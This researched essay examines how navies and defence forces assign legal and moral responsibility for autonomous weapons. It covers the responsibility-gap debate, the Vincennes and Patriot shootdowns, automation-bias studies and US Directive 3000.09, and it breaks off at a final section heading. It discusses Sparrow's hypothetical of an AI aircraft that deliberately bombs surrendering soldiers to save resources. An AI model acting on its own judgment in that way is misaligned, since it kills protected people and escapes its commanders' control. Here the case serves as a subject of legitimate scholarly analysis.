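# How navies and defence forces allocate responsibility for autonomous and AI-enabled operations

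## What responsibility means in a chain of command, and what autonomy changes

Armed forces now use weapons that select their own targets, uncrewed vessels, and software that proposes strikes to commanders. Law, orders and appointments determine who approves such systems, who controls them in use and who answers when they cause unlawful or unintended harm. Responsibility is a duty that a named person, office or state holds for a decision or outcome. Accountability means having to explain that decision or outcome to an authority that can impose consequences. An officer may be responsible for a missile launch but never become accountable for it, because nobody with power over her asks her to explain it.

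In a hypothetical wartime engagement, a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a strait. At night its combat software detects a small fast craft, compares the radar and infrared data with patterns from earlier contacts, and classifies the craft as a hostile attack boat. The ship's defensive system fires a missile at the craft, which is actually a fishing boat with six people aboard.

Many people contributed to the fishermen's deaths. A designer trained the classifier, mostly on recordings from other waters, and a tester measured its error rate, mostly in daylight. An official read the test report and approved the system for the fleet. A force commander sent the frigate into the strait and authorised automatic fire inside a defined area. The captain switched on the automatic mode, and an operator watching the display had about twelve seconds to cancel. None of them meant to kill fishermen,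 but a different decision by any one of them might well have saved the fishermen's lives.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Four sets of rules could apply to the sinking, each with its own test and its own consequences.

The broadest form is the responsibility of the state under international law. A state is responsible for any breach of its obligations by a person whose conduct is legally attributed to it. That includes the whole crew and the approving official, though a designer at a private firm is a harder case. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this as a collective form of responsibility. It requires a breach, but not a guilty individual. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, does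 not forbid every civilian death. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions. Whether an unintended sinking violates any of these requirements is often unclear, and the study counts this among the main difficulties with autonomous weapons.

Individual criminal liability is much narrower. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the founding treaty of the court in The Hague, requires "intent and knowledge" unless a provision says otherwise. For a consequence such as a civilian death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates that intent or knowledge. So a captain who honestly took the fishing boat for an attack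 craft has committed no crime under the statute, and the same would hold if a human lookout had misread the silhouette. An operator who knew the boat was civilian and let the missile go could be liable. An order from above would excuse her only if she had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Liability for helping with a crime usually requires acting "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which neither the designer nor anyone else here did. National courts matter as much as the one in The Hague. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026), many states have made violations in civil wars, too, war crimes under their own law.

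Command responsibility is a special form of criminal liability. It makes a superior liable for failing to deal with subordinates' crimes, as distinct from ordering them. A factsheet from the same organisation, *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, gives the elements:

- The accused had authority over a subordinate.
- The accused knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was committing a crime or about to commit one.
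- The accused was able to prevent the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The "reason to know" standard covers commanders who fail to keep themselves informed. Courts look for effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent and punish, so formal rank alone does not decide responsibility. Prosecutors need not show that the commander's failure caused the crime. The ICRC is explicit that this is not strict liability, because the law requires only steps that were within the commander's power. The Yugoslavia tribunal's Čelebići judgment, as reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, bases the doctrine on "the power of the superior to control the acts of his subordinates".

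The doctrine of command responsibility does not work when the frigate's software takes the subordinate's place. The ICC's statute covers crimes "committed by forces" under the commander's control, and the court has jurisdiction only over natural persons. Software has no intent in the statute's sense and cannot commit a crime. If no crew member committed one either, the captain had no crime to prevent or punish, however badly the software behaved.

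That leaves military discipline and loss of command. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, mentions "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for superiors who let breaches happen. A navy can reprimand a captain or remove her from command for poor judgement without proving a crime, and navies traditionally hold captains responsible for nearly everything their ships do. After the sinking, disciplinary action would be the most likely consequence for the crew. But the navy is judging its own people, and a disciplinary board has little power over an engineer at a supplier or an official who has since moved to another ministry.

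### Duties that exist before the shot

A chain of command assigns duties before anyone fires. A commander who delegates authority keeps the duty to supervise. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, she must still make sure that her forces know their obligations, prevent breaches, and punish those that occur. The force commander can let the captain decide when to open fire and still be responsible for sending a system with poor night performance into a strait full of fishing boats.

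Most of this delegation happens through rules of engagement, the orders that state whom a force may fire on, where and with which weapons, and which rank must approve. For an automatic system, these rules become settings, such as an area on the chart, a time limit, a list of target types or a minimum distance from shipping lanes. A commander who permits automatic fire against fast craft closing within five nautical miles has already made part of the targeting decision for every future contact of that kind, without seeing any of them.

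The weapon review comes even earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers work from design documents and test results, ask whether a crew can direct the weapon at a specific military target, and may recommend conditions, such as use in open water only. The review assesses the weapon's expected use and doesn't approve any particular attack. A captain who uses the system outside the reviewed conditions can't rely on the review to avoid responsibility.

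AI makes this procedure harder to apply. Software that changes after the review, through an update or learning in service, is no longer quite what the lawyers examined. It is debatable whether the duty covers decision-support software, since it applies no force. Outsiders also learn little about how well reviews work, which is presumably why Bo and colleagues urged states to share more about their reviews, legal advice to forces and investigations of harmful incidents.

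States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2019 they adopted guiding principles in the treaty's expert group. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Bo and colleagues write that it remains unclear what such a chain looks like for an autonomous weapon.

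### When the human decides

Much of the argument about autonomy is about when a human makes the decision. Each arrangement between crew and machine puts that decision at a different moment, when different information is available.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or proposes targets and actions but does not itself apply force. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; developers now train them on data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, place them in a standard military model of decision-making, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software filters sensor data for the first two stages and can rank options for the third, while a person acts. If the frigate had worked this way, the software would have labelled the craft and the captain would have ordered the missile. She would have decided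 last, seconds before the shot, but relied on the software's interpretation of the sensor data. Wood and colleagues note the common objection that such systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The decisive human act is activation, which may come minutes or days before the shot. The person who activates the weapon chooses an area, a duration and a kind of target, but not the individual target.

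The loop terms describe what a person can do after activation. With a human in the loop, a person must start each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine can start engagements itself while a person supervises and can stop them, so the system is still an autonomous weapon. The frigate's operator was on the loop, so hesitating would let the system sink the boat, whereas a system with a human in the loop would hold fire until the operator acted.

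Neither term guarantees that a person makes a considered decision. An operator who approves forty targets an hour after only a glance at each is still in the loop. The United States therefore frames its standard around "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, and many states and campaigners ask for meaningful human control. Under such control, people understand, direct and can stop a weapon well enough to answer for its effects.

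### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias first argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that no person can fairly be held responsible for some harms caused by autonomous systems. He was writing about learning machines in general.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
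2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual hands control from the maker to the user. The user answers for what the machine does within its specification, and the maker answers when it departs from it. If a candle burns down the house, blame the person who lit it; if it explodes, blame the manufacturer.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules as it goes. It does so partly by trial and error, so mistakes belong to its normal working and are not defects in its making.
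4. Nobody can supervise such a machine adequately where it has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, then, neither maker nor user has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, so it must face the responsibility gap. His cases are mostly civilian, including an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. He argues that we can know that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance without knowing who is responsible for the one that fails.

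The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which applies in full only to machines that keep learning after delivery. If a navy freezes the software before the ship sails, its testers can examine a fixed system. This narrows the gap but does not close it because, as Matthias points out, nobody can read what a neural network has stored, and engineers can only probe it with test cases. Tests run mostly in daylight reveal little about how the system will behave at night.

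Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and drew a stronger conclusion from it. He imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The AI does this deliberately and not through a targeting error, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death. Killing without that, he writes, treats the enemy like vermin, and it would also leave nobody to prosecute for war crimes. He argues that the designers may not be responsible, because they may have disclosed that the machine can pick wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. More fundamentally, a machine with real autonomy can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged,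 and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But unlike a shell, the machine makes choices, and if orders influence those choices without determining them, the officer is blamed for decisions she did not control. Sparrow also rules out the machine itself, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and only a being that can suffer can be punished. He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to carry the guilt. He concludes that deploying the weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who will take the blame.

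Sparrow concedes that the weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. By his account, the frigate's classifier, which confused two kinds of small boat, belongs in the same category as an artillery shell. Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, see newer battle-management software moving closer to the case Sparrow describes, because it can set goals and plan actions, and because its parts can interact in ways that nobody programmed. Sparrow also argues that keeping a human in the loop will not settle the problem permanently, because the speed of combat will press navies and air forces to remove the human. A pilot who fires on a computer's identification of friend and foe, he notes, already depends on a judgement that she did not make.

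### Replies to the argument

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue the opposite, that whoever deploys a nearly autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does. They say Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is clearly responsible for killings by the children it abducted in Uganda, along with the adults who helped him arm them. Giving a dangerous task to an agent who is not competent to do it is negligent, they argue, like handing a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. Responsibility for a nearly autonomous weapon may therefore extend up to senior officers and politicians.

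This seems right for a commander who had reason to doubt the machine, but it is less persuasive where everyone had good grounds to trust it. For that case, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. A bridge's tolerance level is how reliable it must be, given its cost, its value and the people it puts at risk. If the bridge collapses because the engineer skimped on the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five, the driver is responsible. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame. Weapons that classify targets look more like drugs than bridges, in that a single failure does not show whether the product met its standard. One patient's hallucinations, for example, cannot show whether a malaria drug causes them in more than one case per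 thousand. Only the record across many patients can show that.

Another reply is that existing law already covers most careless cases. If the force commander had read that the classifier failed against small boats at night and sent the frigate in anyway, that would be reckless. It might not be a war crime, because knowing of a risk falls well short of knowing that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, that the war crime of indiscriminate attack has no agreed international definition, and that failure to take precautions is not a crime in itself. A disciplinary tribunal could certainly act against the commander. The state could also be held responsible for the combined conduct of several people, though the claimant must still show which agent breached which rule and how the breaches connect.

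Some philosophers would assign responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility among its members and can do so for these weapons too. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Sparrow's objection about fairness is much weaker when that person volunteered and knew the terms. The volunteer can risk her office and career and agree to explain the outcome in public, but her signature cannot make her guilty of a war crime, because it does not supply the intent and knowledge that the crime requires. Assigning responsibility in advance therefore works for discipline and political accountability but does little to establish criminal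 responsibility.

### Harms that remain uncovered

The clearest case that remains is an accident everyone had allowed for. Say the navy accepted one false "hostile" classification per 10,000 civilian contacts, and its ships meet 50,000 such contacts a year in automatic mode. Officials then know that the software will misclassify about five boats a year, but not which ones. Each engagement may comply with every order, the review may have been sound, and no one may have been careless. A human lookout also makes honest mistakes, and criminal law does not punish those either. But someone decides in advance how often the software may be wrong, which nobody does for a lookout. That decision matters more than anything the operator did in her twelve seconds, and it is the hardest to examine under rules about individual attacks.

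Fault can also be spread across several people, with each person's share too minor to punish. Suppose the boat sank because the tester hurried, the official skimmed the report, and the captain marked a slightly too large area on the chart. Even if all three lapses were needed to cause the sinking, each may fall short of a crime or even a disciplinary offence. In that case, only the state can answer for the combined failure.

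A machine may also do something that would be a crime if a person did it, as in Sparrow's example of the bombing of a surrendering column. A commander who had no warning has committed no crime, and command responsibility does not apply because no subordinate has committed one either. But a commander who sends the same machine out again after such an incident knows what it can do, which makes intent or recklessness far easier to argue.

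All four kinds of responsibility depend on an investigator being able to reconstruct what happened. Bo and colleagues think that autonomous weapons could make this harder, because their inner workings are opaque, or easier, because they keep digital logs. The frigate's log might show the classification, the launch time and the seconds in which the operator did nothing, but probably not why the software misclassified a fishing boat as an attack craft.

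## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Crews supervising automated air defences have destroyed the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew misreported accurate data from the ship's computer, whereas in Iraq the Patriot computer misclassified the aircraft and the crews had little other information to rely on.

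### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

During the Iran–Iraq War the US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, commanders told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the loss of Flight 655, and his findings, with comments by two superiors, make up the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In his account, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes expected trouble because Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft share, and intelligence staff had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. On the morning of the shootdown, Iranian gunboats fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. The Vincennes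 closed on the boats, opened fire at 06:43 GMT and entered Iranian waters during the fight. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. The radar measures an aircraft's position, height and speed. Separate identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to the aircraft's transponder, which replies in one of several modes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to infer the type from the data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his comments that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

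The crew controls how much Aegis does by itself by activating rules that the Navy calls doctrine. On 3 July these rules made the system interrogate tracks once a minute, label certain very fast, high-flying contacts as assumed enemies and raise alerts for some inbound aircraft. Flight 655 triggered no alert. Several people were in the loop, because only the captain, Will Rogers, and his tactical action officer could release weapons, and a launch also required several operators to press the right buttons in sequence.

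In the timeline below, the middle column comes mainly from the ship's data tapes and the right-hand column from testimony, logs and radio recordings. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, replying in Mode III | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing guidance |
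| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends a first warning on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s, and an officer tags the track "F-14" on the large display |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles. He agrees but orders a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge |
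| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile leaves 17 seconds later and hits at 06:54:43 |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. A round had jammed in one of the ship's two main guns, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room.

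The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 probably began because the identification supervisor's transponder equipment was receiving signals from the wrong area. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the area his equipment covered did not move with the selected aircraft. He had to move it by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there had sent the Mode II reply, and that atmospheric conditions had carried the signal unusually far. The reply appeared only briefly and Aegis never attached it to Flight 655, but by then several people had heard "F-14" on the ship's internal circuits.

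The crew's belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, kept reporting that it was losing altitude and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening distorts new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also accepted that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude. Several operators later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

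Rogers would have had to look for the error to catch it, because the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, who had the correct figure on his console but did not check it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. The crew's warnings on distress frequencies did not help either, and, as Snopes notes, the crew did not try the air traffic control frequencies on which a civilian pilot was most likely to respond.

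The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of her crew took it for an Iranian pilgrim flight, and her captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and partly because he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier than that of the Vincennes's captain, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gunfight.

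### Who answered for Flight 655

Fogarty designated four officers as parties to the inquiry: the task force commander, the air-warfare adviser, the tactical action officer and Rogers. Nobody who had designed or bought Aegis was a party. Staff from the Navy's Aegis programme office helped analyse the tapes, so the people responsible for the system helped judge how well it had worked. That was probably hard to avoid, since few others could have read the data.

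The inquiry found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American sailor or officer. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given and within the rules of engagement. He rated Aegis's performance as excellent and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, was more critical of the air-warfare adviser and thought the adviser's final report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had made a difference. He held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. He also argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft in much the same way without the F-14 report, because it would still have been an assumed enemy, closing fast and not answering.

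If Crowe was right, the most important decision was the guidance to assume that flights out of Iran were hostile until proven otherwise. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance, but Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

While the findings were still under review, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaks that blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. The sensors were accurate throughout, but the leaks were less fair to the operators, because several of their mistakes followed from the design. The transponder equipment picked up signals from the wrong place unless somebody adjusted it, and the captain's main display omitted the one measurement that would have contradicted his crew. One officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons during the launch sequence, and his console kept displaying the message "SELECT WEAPON". He was inexperienced in that post, and Rogers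 had moved a more capable officer to the adviser's seat beside him, which Crist thought had removed a second check on the air picture.

No one was punished. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one officer, whose name is blacked out, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wrote that it "should be withdrawn", according to a memo in another release of the US Department of Defense report. Carlucci and Crowe then announced that nobody in the Navy would face discipline, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The site's figure of $213,103.45 per passenger is the total divided by 290, and people from six countries were aboard, so it is a poor guide to what any family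 received.

The changes were mostly to equipment and training. Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder equipment follow a selected aircraft. He also wanted live missile exercises in which some incoming drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers, so crews would have to tell them apart.

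After the engagement, the ship reported a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet. Crowe first said publicly that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The taped data disproved both claims, and the inquiry might have gone differently without it. But investigators could not extract data from the display system that Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer were using, so nobody could establish what those three had called up on their consoles.

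### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each track by its flight path and other characteristics and, according to MIT Technology Review, displays the results to operators as icons on a screen. In Iraq the batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design was necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war.

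On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated the aircraft, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

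The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that its crew had limited contact with headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, in which somebody might have recognised a returning aircraft.

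The classification criteria were broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to possess. The computer also counted the absence of an IFF reply towards a hostile classification, so the crew gained no new evidence when they interrogated the Tornado and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft should also have been identifiable by a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the Patriot battery had not loaded those codes.

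British and American investigators worked in parallel and shared evidence, but their public explanations emphasised different causes. According to Aviation Week, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing procedures. The RAF board accepted the transponder fault as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned the Patriot battery: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Ministry of Defence called the Patriot crew fully trained, though more in generic threats than in spotting false alarms, whereas FlightGlobal described them as newly trained.

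Early in April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the aircraft was misclassified as a ballistic missile. Central Command had not announced a finding on this loss when it published its conclusion on the Tornado. The Defense Science Board discussed the two shootdowns together and cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three general weaknesses: the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises; air defence systems did not share a common picture; and Patriot's protocols, displays and software suited a different kind of war.

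According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the service had for 12 years trained the officers who control Patriot engagements mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied".

The number of friendly flights made these weaknesses much more dangerous. During the campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and wrongly shot down two aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements were therefore errors, which is presumably how the US Army Research Laboratory arrived at its figure of 18 per cent, a rate it called unacceptable. A crew that saw a hostile icon needed to know this rate, rather than the rate of one shootdown per 20,000 or so sorties, because it measures how often the system was wrong when it led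 someone to fire.

Several American bodies investigated the shootdowns, including an Army board of inquiry, the Army Inspector General and the Air Force. The public summaries by the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board do not blame any individual or mention discipline or compensation. The science board's full report is classified. The RAF's senior reviewing officer called for every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and for a cockpit warning whenever the transponder failed. For Patriot, the science board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control.

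### Experiments on human checking

Both cases involved a few minutes of combat under unusual pressures, so they cannot show how often supervisors miss a machine's mistakes. Experiments can measure that more directly, though without the danger. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were representative in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and consisted of urban adults in China and Russia. Respondents made their own identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design let the researchers count cases of automation bias, where someone drops a correct answer for a machine's bad advice, and of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, where someone rejects a machine's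 good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make operators worse at catching errors if it teaches them what the software can do but little about how it fails.

Soldiers might defer to software more than the public does, because they expect to fight at high speed, or check it more carefully, because they expect to live with the results. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this by giving the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people of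 similar age and education from the nine-country study. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than this group and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak. With one yes-or-no answer per person, groups of these sizes would have to differ by about seven percentage points for researchers to confidently rule out chance. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were students answering a survey of about 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

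The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, which probably made their task easier. The Patriot crew first saw the Tornado as an icon that already classified it as a missile, so they never had a judgement of their own to compare with the computer's.

More accurate software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was consistently high than with aids whose accuracy varied. A record like Patriot's against real missiles in Iraq, with eight successes and a probable ninth, would lead a crew to stop checking the system's output.

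Kahn and colleagues go further than the inquiry's evidence when they present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the crew had no such identification to reject. The system had the correct altitude and a transponder code that both civilian and military aircraft use, but the key officers did not look at them. They trusted their colleagues too much, which neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion quite describes.

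### What this means for approval and veto rules

The crew of the Vincennes in effect followed a rule that a person must approve each engagement. They still shot down Flight 655 because such a rule does not specify what that person must check first. A stricter rule could require the approving officer, or someone at his side, to read the altitude from the console before firing. Crowe similarly suggested that the captain's adviser or the air-warfare coordinator should confirm important reports, particularly those that arrive just before the firing point.

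To help the Patriot crew, an approval rule would have needed to guarantee them evidence that the computer had not already used, such as a call to headquarters or a list of aircraft due back. Without such evidence, human approval adds little information. The same problem arises with software that proposes targets for strikes, even when the approving officer has more than a minute to decide.

Testing supervisors is as important as testing the machine. A navy may know its classifier's error rate without knowing how many of those errors the crew would catch. It can find out by adding false alarms to exercises, much as Fogarty proposed with his drones, and counting how many the operators catch. Armed forces rarely publish such figures, and the cadet study cannot replace them.

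The Patriot crew had to fire the missile themselves, so hesitating would probably have saved the Tornado. If they had only had a veto, like the operator on the hypothetical frigate, they would have had to intervene to save it. Veto arrangements are common for defensive systems, and US policy has more lenient approval requirements for them.

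## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

US policy allows the armed forces to build and field an autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it twice, and many defensive systems do not need that approval. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, then in the same post, approved the revised version in January 2023.

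### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides, regardless of how advanced the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. The directive calls an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised".

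Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy vessels is such a group, but a type of vessel is not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if its crew sends it against the four boats now leaving a harbour, but autonomous if the crew sends it along the same route to attack any boat of that class. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on, so the classification can depend on how the crew uses a weapon as well as on its design.

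The directive covers non-lethal weapons too. It does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vessels, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

### What the human-judgment standard requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of war and even between functions of the same weapon. The Service adds that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. On that reading, an officer who checks a strait for civilian traffic and then sends in an autonomous vessel may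 have exercised enough judgment, even if she never sees the boat it sinks. Many states that call for meaningful human control would probably want more from her.

The standard is mainly a rule for designers, since it concerns what the weapon must make possible. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show clearly which actions are left to the operator and which the machine will take. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither clause requires an operator to consult a second source before firing, as the Patriot crew in Iraq needed to do.

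The secretaries who head the Army, Navy and Air Force must certify that operators are properly trained, make sure lawyers review each weapon, and arrange monitoring after it enters service. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as space, must use each weapon as it was tested and approved, and as its operators were trained to use it.

The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. These thresholds are close to the tolerance level that Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering. The Department of Defense explains in its glossary that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing, but it gives no figure for those levels.

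### The two approvals, the exemptions and the waiver

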